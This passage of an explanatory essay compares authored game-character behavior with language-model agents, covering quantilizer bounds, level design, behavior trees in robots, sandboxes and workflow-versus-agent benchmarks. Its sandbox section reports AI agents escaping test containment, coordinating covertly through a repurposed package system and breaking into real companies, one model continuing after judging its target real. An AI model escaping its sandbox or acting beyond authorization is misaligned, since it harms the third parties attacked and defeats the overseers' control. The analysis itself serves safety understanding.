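The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base's expected cost. So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's. The developer doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are or which actions have them.

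Suppose a trusted person doing some task causes serious harm once in 10,000 tries, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then causes serious harm with a probability of at most

(1/0.01) × (1/10,000) = 100/10,000 = 1/100

To see where the bound comes from, imagine 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which is disastrous. The quantilizer keeps the 100 with the highest scores and picks one at random. If the disastrous action exploits a flaw in the score, it may well be among the 100, but the quantilizer then has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. A program that maximizes the score would pick it every time if it ranked highest.

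Best-of-N has a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. The quantilizer gets a higher expected score under the same limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other strategy gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer if no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its base probability.

Some utility systems in games work somewhat like quantilizers, choosing at random among the high-scoring actions. Dill requires that every action such a program might choose be reasonable. People can check this in a game because they wrote the list of actions, but an agent's developer needs some other source of reasonable actions.

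### Finding a base to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. For a common task such as answering refund requests, a company could use records of what experienced employees did, but no such records exist for a task that no person has done before.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a prediction of a trusted person is not the same as the person, so a language model trained to predict human text may not be a good substitute. They studied a related safeguard that penalizes an agent in training for moving too far from such a predictive model. They proved that it can be unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent, and an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the problem matters in practice.

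The quantilizer's bound has a similar weakness. A careful employee might delete a customer database once in a million tasks, but a model of that employee might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. With q = 0.01, the bound on the chance of deletion is 1 in 10, because it is based on the model, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would be if it were based on the employee.

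The proof also assumes that any effects the score doesn't measure are harmful. Carey shows that the guarantee fails if ordinary actions can also do unlimited unmeasured good, because a quantilizer may stop choosing those actions. In that case, only imitating the base has a guarantee. If the possible unmeasured harm is small, maximizing the score may be better. Quantilizers are most useful for tasks in which a rare action could do a great deal of damage.

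### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to a single choice, and an agent may make hundreds in one task. If each choice independently has a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in 100 choices is about 63%. For a person with a 1 in 10,000 chance per choice, it is about 1%.

Quantilizing each choice separately can greatly increase the risk of harm that depends on a combination of choices. Suppose an agent picks a file and then picks where to send it, and harm occurs only if it sends a private file to a public place. In the base distribution, the agent picks a private file 1 time in 100 and, independently, a public place 1 time in 100, so it leaks a private file 1 time in 10,000. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01, private files could make up the entire top 1% of files, and public places the entire top 1% of destinations.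 The agent would then leak a private file every time, 10,000 times as often as in the base distribution.

Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps brings the limit back to 1 in 100, but the developer then has to sample and score whole plans, which is difficult when the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way.

### How small q has to be

Raising q makes a quantilizer safer, but also makes it behave more like the base. Carey's experiments suggest that this can remove most of the benefit. In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward for as long as possible, but its proxy score measured only how far it leaned forward. A program trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Carey also collected more than 3,800 runs in which people controlled the robot, and trained networks to imitate either all of the runs or only the highest-scoring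 ones.

The network with q = 0.01, which imitated the top 1% of runs, did much better than the network that imitated every run. Networks with larger values of q barely improved on plain imitation. In two other tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation but still beat the programs that maximized the score. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

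Harder tasks may need a much smaller q. If a careful person finds a working solution only once in 1,000 tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.001 to find one nearly every time. With the same base harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk of harm could then be as high as 1 in 10. *Embedded Agency* warns that a developer who keeps lowering q may see performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

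A small q also makes quantilizers harder to build. With q = 0.01, a developer can approximate one by sampling a few hundred plans from the base, scoring them, and picking at random from the top 1%. With q at one in a million, the developer would need to sample millions of plans for every decision, so the agent would have to learn to produce the rare good ones directly. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

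## Game designers control the whole world

The studios' success with authored behavior may depend on something that builders of agents lack. The company that writes a guard's behavior also builds the corridor he patrols and decides what is in it. If the two don't fit, it can change either one. This leads to an objection to the argument from game AI:

1. Authored behavior is reliable only in situations that its author provided for.
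2. A game studio also writes the situations, so it can leave out the ones its characters would handle badly.
3. An agent's developer doesn't write the websites, files and people that the agent will meet.
4. Authored behavior could therefore work well in games and badly for agents.

The objection is that giving agents the same properties as authored game behavior would take too much work, because a developer who can't leave situations out has to provide for all of them. Someone can raise this objection and still accept that studios prefer authored behavior and want control.

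### How studios write the world

In *Halo 2*, level designers placed points on the map that a character could pick as a destination, which Bungie called firing positions. When an enemy needs to shoot at a player hiding behind a crate, the program searches the firing positions available to that enemy rather than the whole room. It looks for one with a clear line to the player's estimated position, at a suitable range for the enemy's weapon.

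Designers grouped the firing positions into areas and the characters into squads. The orders described earlier determine which firing positions a squad's members can use. An order can also have triggers, such as the number of squad members killed or whether the squad has seen the player, and each trigger gives the squad a new order.

*Building a Better Battle*, Isla's slides about *Halo 3*, describes a typical fight built this way. The enemies hold a territory until the player pushes them back to a fallback point and then to a last stand. Isla's diagram of the *Halo 2* method has triggers at 75% and 25% of the squad alive. With those numbers, a squad of eight would fall back after its third death, which leaves 62.5% alive, and make its last stand after its seventh.

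In *Dude, where's my Warthog?*, Isla calls an area a "playground" where the characters may do whatever they want, while the designer moves them from one playground to the next. The software worked out much of the map from its geometry, but it couldn't find every place where a character might jump or climb, so designers marked those places by hand.

Monolith relied on its designers in a similar way for *F.E.A.R.* According to Orkin, their job was to build combat spaces "packed with opportunities for the A.I. to exploit", such as furniture to hide behind, windows to dive through and several entrances for attacking from the side. They didn't script individual characters except for the story. When a player held a door shut, the soldier could dive through a window without a rule linking the two, but only because a designer had put the window there.

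Jacob and colleagues interviewed a designer who described the same division of work. For games with a fixed path, the designer wrote specific sequences of actions for each level. For more open games, the designer gave characters a set of capabilities, then built levels to bring out the intended behavior. Another designer, who worked with reinforcement learning, thought less about the characters' details and more about the props and surroundings that would produce interesting encounters.

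Control of the world therefore helps designers build every kind of character, including those that learn. Agents are harder to build without that control, no matter how much of their behavior a person writes, so the objection alone is no reason to prefer learned behavior.

Even studios find this control harder to maintain as their worlds become more open. According to Isla's slides, *Halo 3* had larger fights, more characters, more open spaces and more directions of attack. In one example, enemies defend three generators, each with a forward position, a fallback and a last stand. That makes nine tasks and up to 72 transitions between them. For *Halo 3*, designers stopped writing the transitions. They gave each task a priority, an activation condition and a maximum number of characters, and the program distributed the squads among the tasks. Isla describes the result as easier to manage but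 less directly controlled, and warns that characters can look "really stupid" if the distribution formula is wrong.

### Counting situations

Suppose that the right action for a character depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a vehicle is nearby, whether the room is dark and whether an ally is in the line of fire. Each condition doubles the number of possible situations, so there are

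2²⁰ = 1,048,576

A designer can remove a condition from a level by making sure that its answer never changes. If the map has no vehicles, no character on it will have to deal with one. Removing ten conditions leaves

2¹⁰ = 1,024

If a tester needed ten seconds for each situation, the full set would take about 121 days without a break, and the reduced set a little under three hours.

An agent's developer usually can't remove any of the conditions. If the passport example were a game, its designer could make sure the company employed only one Alice. The workflow's developer can't do that, and can't stop a user from writing in Portuguese or a website from changing its layout.

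There are partial exceptions. For example, a company can remove many conditions at once by replacing a free-text box with a form that offers three choices, but the form excludes every customer whose problem isn't one of the three.

These counts overstate the work because many combinations never occur and many others call for the same action, so nobody writes a separate rule for each. But the counts also leave out the work of identifying the conditions in the first place. A game's programmers put every condition into the game themselves, though they may not foresee how the conditions combine. An agent's developer may discover a condition only when it causes the agent to make a mistake. This is probably the more serious difference, since more testing time doesn't help with a condition that nobody has thought of.

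### A response and a suitable response

It is easy to give a character some response to every situation. Imagine a guard with this priority list:

1. If badly hurt, flee.
2. If an enemy is in view, fight.
3. Patrol.

The third entry has no test, so it runs whenever the first two tests fail. If being hurt and having an enemy in view are two of the 20 conditions, these three lines cover all 1,048,576 situations, with the guard fleeing in 524,288, fighting in 262,144 and patrolling in the other 262,144.

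Some of these responses may still be unsuitable. If another of the 20 conditions is whether a hostage is standing in front of the enemy, the guard shoots toward a hostage in 131,072 situations, half of those in which he fights. The program never reaches the default in these situations because the test for fighting passes first, although its author was thinking of enemies without hostages. A default catches only situations that match no test, and an unforeseen situation can easily match a test that someone wrote for a different one.

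The rat in *F.E.A.R.* also patrolled more or less by default, since it had no way to attack. This was good enough because players don't expect much from a rat and nothing depended on its success.

A common default for an agent is to stop and ask a person. This is suitable more often than patrolling would be, though stopping halfway through a task can also do damage. This default also has the same problem as the guard's. If a programmer wrote the passport workflow to fetch the document for the first search result, the workflow treats a search that finds two Alices as a success and fetches one of their passports, possibly the wrong one, without asking.

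A language model can do better here because it can read the request in Portuguese and may detect that the search returned two people, even if no programmer thought of either case. This is the best reason to leave more of an agent's behavior to the model. But a model produces some output for almost any input, so its response to an unforeseen situation is no more reassuring than the guard's default. The developer still has to find out how often such responses are suitable.

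### Characters outside their intended setting

If authored behavior works in games because studios match the world to the character, it should fail when a studio puts a character in a world that doesn't fit it. Many of the commercial developers in Jacob and colleagues' interviews had seen this happen. One engineer worked on a shooter-like action game in which a large boss monster became playable on a map built for small creatures. The monster couldn't reach the players, so it stood still, and the fights were boring.

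The team wrote extra scripting on top of the monster's behavior tree. When a player hid where the monster couldn't follow, the monster moved away to lure the player out, then returned to its normal behavior. An engineer on a different shooter similarly couldn't modify the existing characters' behavior trees for new scenes, even when the old and new scenes had a lot in common.

Even when a planner chose its own order of actions, its behavior depended on the level. The same engineer found that behavior that worked in small "gray box" levels, rough versions made of plain shapes, was hard to reproduce in the finished levels because they had more physical detail.

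These few developers' recollections can't show how often characters fail in new settings, but they support the objection's first step. They also show that game AI doesn't always fit its world as well as the objection assumes, and that studios respond by watching for failures and patching them. An agent's developer can do the same. But the studio could also have lowered a ledge or kept the monster off that map, while a developer whose agent gets stuck on another company's website can only change the agent.

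### Behavior trees in robots

Robotics offers a better test, because robot designers adopted behavior trees from games but do not control the world their robots move in. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), a study of robotics applications, lists *Halo 2* in its references, and *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) cites a chapter from a handbook for game programmers. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* was published earlier, in 2017.

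*Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) found rapidly growing use of behavior trees in open-source projects that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. It also found that developers structured and reused their behavior trees much as they did their state machines. The growth therefore shows that people found behavior trees usable outside games, but it doesn't show that the trees handled unforeseen situations any better than the older state machines did.

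*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026), a preprint still under review, looks more closely at what developers gain. One of the researchers visited a car manufacturer in Sweden weekly for three months and helped two people there introduce behavior trees. Their robot, an arm on an overhead frame, picked items out of boxes and put them on a mobile robot, which took them to a worker.

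The company's existing tool combined a planner with state machines because its developers wanted flexible missions without hard-coded sequences. A safety expert at the company found it hard to follow why the planner had chosen a sequence, which made risks difficult to assess and discuss with other teams. She said a behavior tree let people add operators' and safety experts' requirements early. She found the trees easier to understand than the existing tool but harder to start programming with.

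The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used behavior trees, about two thirds of them from industry. Of these, 79% agreed that behavior trees make decision-making easier to read, and 3% disagreed. When asked whether the trees cope well as systems become more complex, 48% agreed, 19% disagreed and 32% were neutral. The survey left out people who had never used behavior trees and probably missed many who had tried them and lost interest, so the results may make the trees look better than they are.

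The preprint gives an example of what a tree needs when its author doesn't control the world. The robot has to carry objects from one station to another, and its tree has two main branches:

1. If the battery is below 30%, look up the location of the charging station, plan a path, drive there and charge until full.
2. Otherwise, drive to the first station, try up to three times to pick up the object, drive to the second station and put it down.

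The program checks the battery continuously. If the charge drops during a delivery, the robot stops, recharges, and resumes without repeating completed steps. A game character needs little of this. A *Halo* soldier has no battery to recharge, and programmers can make picking up a gun work every time.

The added checks cover only the problems that someone foresaw. Suppose a parked cart blocks every path to the charging station. The robot cannot plan a path, so the first branch fails, and under the usual rules for such trees the program tries the second. The robot then goes back to carrying objects, which is unsuitable when its battery is nearly empty. A developer who foresaw the blockage could add a branch that stops the robot and calls a person.

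Checks like these add up. One participant at the car company said that even a short sequence with a few possible branches "results in a branching explosion". He thought behavior trees suited tasks with predictable flows, while changing and uncertain surroundings called for planners. A survey respondent said that a developer working deep inside one part of a large tree still has to pay attention to conditions the program checks on the other side of it. The respondent thought hierarchical state machines probably scale better, though four others reported the opposite from their own work.

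Developers can combine planning with behavior trees. PlanSys2, a planning system for the newer version of ROS, searches for a plan and then uses a behavior tree to carry it out. However, 67.6% of survey respondents had never used a planning algorithm to create or modify a tree. That weakens the claim that authored trees need planners, though many of these developers may have had predictable tasks.

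Their surroundings were probably partly controlled too. The arm at the car company moved between three locations in a workplace that its owner had arranged. Such a factory is less controlled than a game level but more controlled than the open internet, because the owner can mark the floor, keep carts out of the way and train the workers. The success of behavior trees there is only partial evidence that they would suit an agent that browses the web.

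*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez et al., 2025) describes another system, one that must handle whatever a person might type. A language model interprets the command and matches it to a behavior prepared by programmers, such as following a person, and a behavior tree controls how the robot carries it out. The software can also check the battery and the robot's status first. If no prepared behavior matches, it tells the user that it couldn't understand or carry out the command. The system supports a four-legged robot and a small drone, and the researchers report an average accuracy of about 94% from command to execution.

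Here the model handles the variety of human language, and people still write what the robot can do. If each command independently succeeded 94% of the time, a series of ten would succeed without any failures about 54% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the robot does when a command fails.

The robotics evidence therefore weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The trees' readability carried over best from games, and it didn't depend on designers controlling the whole world. But designers needed that control to ensure suitable behavior in every situation, so in robotics they had to compensate by adding checks, retries and planners, or by keeping the workplace predictable.

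### Sandboxes

A developer can also try to control the agent's world by running the agent in a sandbox. The developer then decides which files exist, which programs the agent can start and which other computers it can reach, much as a level designer decides where to put the windows. A coding agent might get a copy of a project and no internet connection. Customers can't interrupt it, colleagues can't edit the files while it works, and if it deletes everything, the developer can start again with a new copy. The sandbox therefore removes conditions from the earlier calculation.

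A developer loses this control when an agent's work has to leave the sandbox. A sandbox suits coding well because a person can review the changed code before anyone uses it. But an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email has to contact people its developer doesn't control.

A sandbox also differs from a game level because there are real computers outside it. The *Deus Ex* players who climbed out of the map on mines were still inside the game. An agent in a sandbox is already using a real computer, and only software and settings separate it from others. If that separation fails, the agent's commands work on the other computers too.

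In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, during internal tests of how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the company's account, summarized in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. They had also turned an internal system for managing software packages into a message board, where they shared information and coordinated without human direction.

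The message board resembles the mines in *Deus Ex* because people built both for one purpose and didn't foresee another. OpenAI had more control over this environment than most developers will have over an agent's surroundings, yet it didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19, six days after the intrusion ended.

The incident shows that a sandbox can't be treated as a fixed part of the world when the agent inside is good at finding flaws in software. A *Halo* soldier, by contrast, never tests the edges of his playground. The incident doesn't show that ordinary agents tend to escape. OpenAI was testing for skill at breaking into computers, had reduced the models' safeguards, and stressed that the conditions differed from those in its products.

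After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, in some cases as early as April. The models were doing exercises that required them to find hidden information in a simulated network. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, had left them connected.

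In the most serious case, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real internet domain. The test's designers hadn't checked whether the names in their fictional world were already in use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model failed to get into the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into that instead.

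Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models mostly acted while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". Enemies in *Halo 2* also act on false beliefs, but Bungie intended them to. In Anthropic's tests, the people in charge shared the models' false belief, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until the July review.

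The models responded to the mistake differently. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that an internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognized that its target was probably real, but it continued, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the test. No one had written a rule for this situation, and only one of the two models eventually responded suitably, so leaving the decision to the model was not a dependable substitute for controlling its world.

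Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The company was judging its own product, and Opus 4.7's decision to continue fits that description less well than the rest. The incidents were rare, involving six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but a company that runs tests on this scale can expect rare failures.

Developers can guard against some of them by testing the boundary. Before each run, for example, a small program could try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if it succeeded. This check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It would have been much less useful to OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability.

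## Game characters have no real task to succeed at

Shooter developers usually want enemies to lose. One designer told Jacob and colleagues that an enemy's role was to die without breaking the player's immersion, so players had to be able to anticipate its moves. If a hand-written guard fights worse than a trained one would, the studio loses little, since it might have had to weaken the trained guard anyway. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, and predictability doesn't help her if the rules that produce it also keep the agent from finding the fix.

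Studios may therefore have given up little to get control. Their preference for it would then be poor evidence that control is worth having when it requires giving up more. This objection challenges the argument's fourth premise, that agents can be constrained, inspectable and tunable without sacrificing too much.

Taken literally, the objection is false, because game characters do have a task and can fail at it. Jacob and colleagues mention *Aliens: Colonial Marines*, a shooter that got bad reviews because its enemies seemed oblivious. But an enemy's task is to give the player a certain experience, so a designer's control helps it succeed. Fixing more of an autonomous agent's behavior could instead make it less successful at its task, and the strength of the objection depends on how much less.

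### Programs built to win at games

A few game-playing programs did have to win. OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side game *Dota 2*, beat the reigning world champions in 2019. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI presented in 2022, beat some of the world's best players of the racing game *Gran Turismo*. All three learned through reinforcement learning, and no designer wrote a list of which maneuvers should take priority over others.

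People still influenced how these programs played, but usually less directly. OpenAI's developers wrote a reward that counted things like resources and kills as well as victory, and they scripted a few decisions by hand, such as the order in which to buy items. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and DeepMind limited how fast it could act. Sony's reward included penalties for collisions, because people don't enjoy racing a driver who wins by ramming them. A developer who disliked a particular move had to change the reward or the training and see what resulted.

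Sony later put a version of Sophy into *Gran Turismo 7*, with races for beginners, intermediate players and experts. Once Sophy became an opponent in a product, the studio had aims beyond winning and again needed a way to make it beatable.

These systems support the objection at the highest level of play. When developers wanted a program to beat champions, they gave up most of their direct control over its moves. But most agents don't have to outperform the best human, so more ordinary game characters are a better comparison.

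Multiplayer bots replace human opponents or teammates, and a bot that plays badly has failed. Jacob and colleagues interviewed 17 people, eight of whom worked on such bots, five of them at game studios. Developers at the studios commonly used state machines, behavior trees, utility systems and planners, so studios author characters even when competence matters. Two of the bot developers said it was harder to make an effective bot for a novice than for an experienced player. An easy enemy can fire slow projectiles that the player dodges. A bot that stands in for a person would look odd doing that, so developers add errors to its aim instead.

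Controlling these bots also took care. One developer warned that changing one set of numbers in a bot's utility system without a matching change elsewhere soon led to "dangerous behaviour". Ordinary bots therefore weaken the claim that studios like authored behavior only because their characters don't need to succeed. But they don't show how much success an agent would lose if its behavior were authored, because nobody compared the hand-written bots with trained ones.

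### Fixed steps against free agents in 2024

Programmers have made that comparison for coding. SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A program gets the report and the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests. In 2024 most research systems for this benchmark were agents that chose their own next steps. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether that freedom was necessary and built a workflow without it:

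1. The model sees the names of the project's files and lists the most suspicious ones. A text search adds others.
2. It sees an outline of those files, picks the relevant classes and functions, and then picks the places to edit.
3. It writes 40 candidate fixes.
4. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The software keeps a test only if it shows the bug in the original code.
5. The software runs the tests on the candidates, discards the worse ones and submits the fix that occurs most often among the rest.

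The model writes the content of almost every step but never decides what happens next. The workflow did better than every open-source agent in the comparison on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem version of SWE-bench.

| System | Model | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | Not given |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
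| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.0% | $2.51 |

Xia and colleagues argue that agents of the time were easily confused. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and each turn depended on the earlier ones, so one wrong step could spoil the rest. Developers also had trouble finding the turn where the mistake happened.

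Agentless's lead was smaller than the headline result suggests. With the same model, it solved 96 problems and AutoCodeRover-v2 solved 92. Several commercial systems did better than both, and the best solved 43%, but their makers hadn't published the code, so other researchers couldn't check how they worked.

The benchmark also had flaws that affected more problems than the four-problem gap. Xia and colleagues read through SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% of the problem descriptions contained the exact fix, 10% left out critical information and 5% suggested a misleading solution. Even so, in 2024 developers seem to have lost little or nothing by setting the order of the steps in advance.

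### Minimal scaffolds and stronger models

Later models needed much less help. The benchmark's maintainers built mini-SWE-agent, which runs a plain agent loop and gives the model one tool, a command line. It has no separate phases for finding, fixing and testing. They announced in July 2025 that this agent, with 100 lines of code, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the program at about 9,000 lines, so the 100-line figure presumably counts only its core.

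Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists results for the same scaffold up to September 2026. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the problems at $1.29 each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% at $0.10 each. The weakest model, Command A, solved 7.8%. Scores on the same scaffold therefore differed by up to 89 percentage points depending on the model.

The scaffold made less difference when the model stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in the minimal scaffold and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in the minimal scaffold and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The products were cheaper than the minimal scaffold, at $0.67 against $1.92 for Opus 4.8 and $0.65 against $1.36 for GPT-5.5.

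All of these scaffolds let the model decide the order of the steps, so the leaderboard shows that a strong model can reach a very high score without a workflow like Agentless, but not how Opus 5 would do inside one. This doesn't mean scaffolds have stopped mattering. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, another set of runs, reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the scaffolding, the test environments and the limits on text length.

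The rise from 32% to 97% also overstates what changed, because Agentless ran on a different set of problems. Models may also have seen some of the answers in training, since the projects and the fixes are public. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for one design to beat another.

### The same model with and without fixed steps

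A fairer test gives one model the same tasks under both arrangements. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, did this for nanophotonics, the design of tiny structures that control light. Their 52 tasks each describe a device in ordinary language, and the system has to produce a design that works in a physics simulation. They compared three arrangements:

- In the fixed workflow, the model fills in a structured form with the device's shape, materials and settings. Software checks the form, simulates the device and returns comments, for up to five rounds.
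- The structured agent chooses its own intermediate steps and can keep notes and read files, but it has to use the same form to run a simulation.
- The coding agent chooses its own steps and also writes its own simulation code.

The table gives each model's success rate, averaged over three groups of tasks.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 11.6% | 32.3% |
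| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1% | 68.9% | 79.8% |

The fixed workflow did far better than the coding agent with the two weaker models, both Gemini 2.5. The coding agent did better with the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though only slightly with the latter.

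That loss is uncertain because each system attempted each task only once. Sonnet's 79.8% corresponds to 43 solved tasks and its 69.1% to 38, so a few lucky runs could account for much of the difference. The scores are also less trustworthy because the model that produced each design wrote the script that judged it. The difference in tokens (pieces of text) used is clearer. With Sonnet, the fixed workflow averaged 314,000 tokens per task and the coding agent 1.37 million. For every model, the workflow got the most successes per token.

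The arrangements also failed in different ways. Of the coding agent's 115 failures across all five models, 50 came mainly from faulty code, misused tools or misplaced files. The fixed workflow had 100 failures and none of that kind, because the model never wrote code or chose where to save anything. The structured agent had the most failures, at 133. Even Sonnet gained nothing from choosing its own steps while it still had to work through the same form, and its success rate rose only when it could also write its own simulations.

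*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of work, with 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medical calculation, planning and customer service. Every task used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Workflows with hand-written steps scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while an agent with the same tools scored 0.56 and cost $1.66. The workflow was cheaper on all 19 tasks and more accurate on 12.

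Results varied widely between tasks. On one set of tax problems, the workflow scored 0.50 and the agent 0.15. On retail customer service, the agent was slightly ahead, at 0.56 to 0.52. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning the workflows, whereas the agent ran on a default prompt. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap, although the researchers found that tuning agents was slow and expensive.

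Results from engineering are mixed. *StructureClaw* (2026), a paper on the analysis of buildings and similar structures, reports that a workflow designed for the field raised the average success rate across nine models to 82.9%, from 22.0% in a generic mode. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts rose from 14.0% to 67.3%. In the generic mode, the system produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but only 25.0% of runs passed a strict check that the model was faithful to the structure. The two modes differed in guidance and checking as well as in who chose the steps, so fixing the order of the steps may explain only part of the gain.

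By contrast, *CAX-Agent* (2026) compared ways for a system to recover from errors while running engineering simulations. When a language model chose the repair, 92.67% of runs finished, versus 77.33% when written rules chose it and 69.33% with no recovery. This would make sense if errors vary more than a programmer can foresee. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) also found that giving the model more freedom helped. With the same model, Qwen3-Coder, agents were better than a pipeline of prompts at getting the code behind published studies to run again.

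Developers can also describe the steps and leave the agent free to depart from them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent 12 tasks with either brief instructions or detailed ones that named specific files and formats. The agent passed more checkpoints on most tasks with the detailed instructions, at a similar cost. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested a more general instruction on 80 command-line tasks, telling GPT-5.4 to research, plan, implement and verify. When the model was set to think briefly, the instruction left accuracy unchanged and raised the cost by 56%. At the highest setting, the agent solved five tasks it had failed without the instruction and failed two it had solved, and the cost fell by 7%. Telling a model where the files are gives it information it lacks, but a strong coding model probably already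 knows to plan before it writes.

How control affects an agent's success therefore depends on the model and on how well people understand the task. When people know the right procedure, as with tax rules, a workflow can raise success as well as predictability, contrary to the objection. The objection is more convincing for strong models on open-ended work, where people may not know how to proceed any better than the model does.

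### The bitter lesson

If models keep improving, the open-ended cases may become typical. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to expect this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and general methods that could use more computing power for search or learning overtook the hand-built ones. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

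A workflow like Agentless contains its developers' understanding of how to fix a bug. If Sutton's pattern holds, such a workflow helps a weak model but later limits a stronger one. The results in *HALO* fit this prediction, although five models on one kind of task are weak evidence for a general law.

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems still relied on human design. People structured the networks that transformed computer vision, for instance, to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. He also objected to the enormous amounts of data and computing that learning requires. People also design parts of a free agent's setup when they choose its tools, write the tests that check its work and decide when it has to stop, so developers have to decide which parts to write.

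Sutton's claim concerns the long run, but a company has to build with the models it can get now. A team that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for photonic design would have been right to fix the steps in advance, even if it expected to discard the workflow when a better model arrived. Sutton's lesson is then a reason to make workflows easy to replace.

*The Bitter Lesson* also concerns methods that perform best on a known measure. In chess, that measure is whether the program wins or loses. Studios mostly had no such measure for their characters, which is why Dill rejected optimization in games. Their continued use of authored behavior is therefore not a counterexample to Sutton. Many agent tasks fall between these cases, with tests that measure part of what people want.

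Computing power can also be used to produce the workflow. Kumar and colleagues had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite a workflow repeatedly. The software kept an edit if it improved accuracy on the training examples, or if it left that accuracy unchanged and improved accuracy on a second set. On eight of the tasks, workflows built this way, using tools that a model had also produced, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-written workflows and 0.44 for an agent with the hand-made tools. The 0.76 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers scored each search's best version on the same data they used to choose it.

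Here search did better than the human authors, as Sutton would predict, but it found an ordinary program with fixed steps. Developers can inspect and constrain such a program even though no person wrote it, so an argument against hand-written steps isn't automatically an argument for agents that choose their steps as they go.

The programs weren't always easy to follow, though. On three tasks the search produced code that used no language model and bypassed the tools its designers had provided. This code was sometimes hundreds of steps long. Most of these solutions also worked on new examples, but the researchers warn that such code can defeat the purpose of having a readable workflow, and they leave auditing it to future work.

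### What builders of agents chose in 2025

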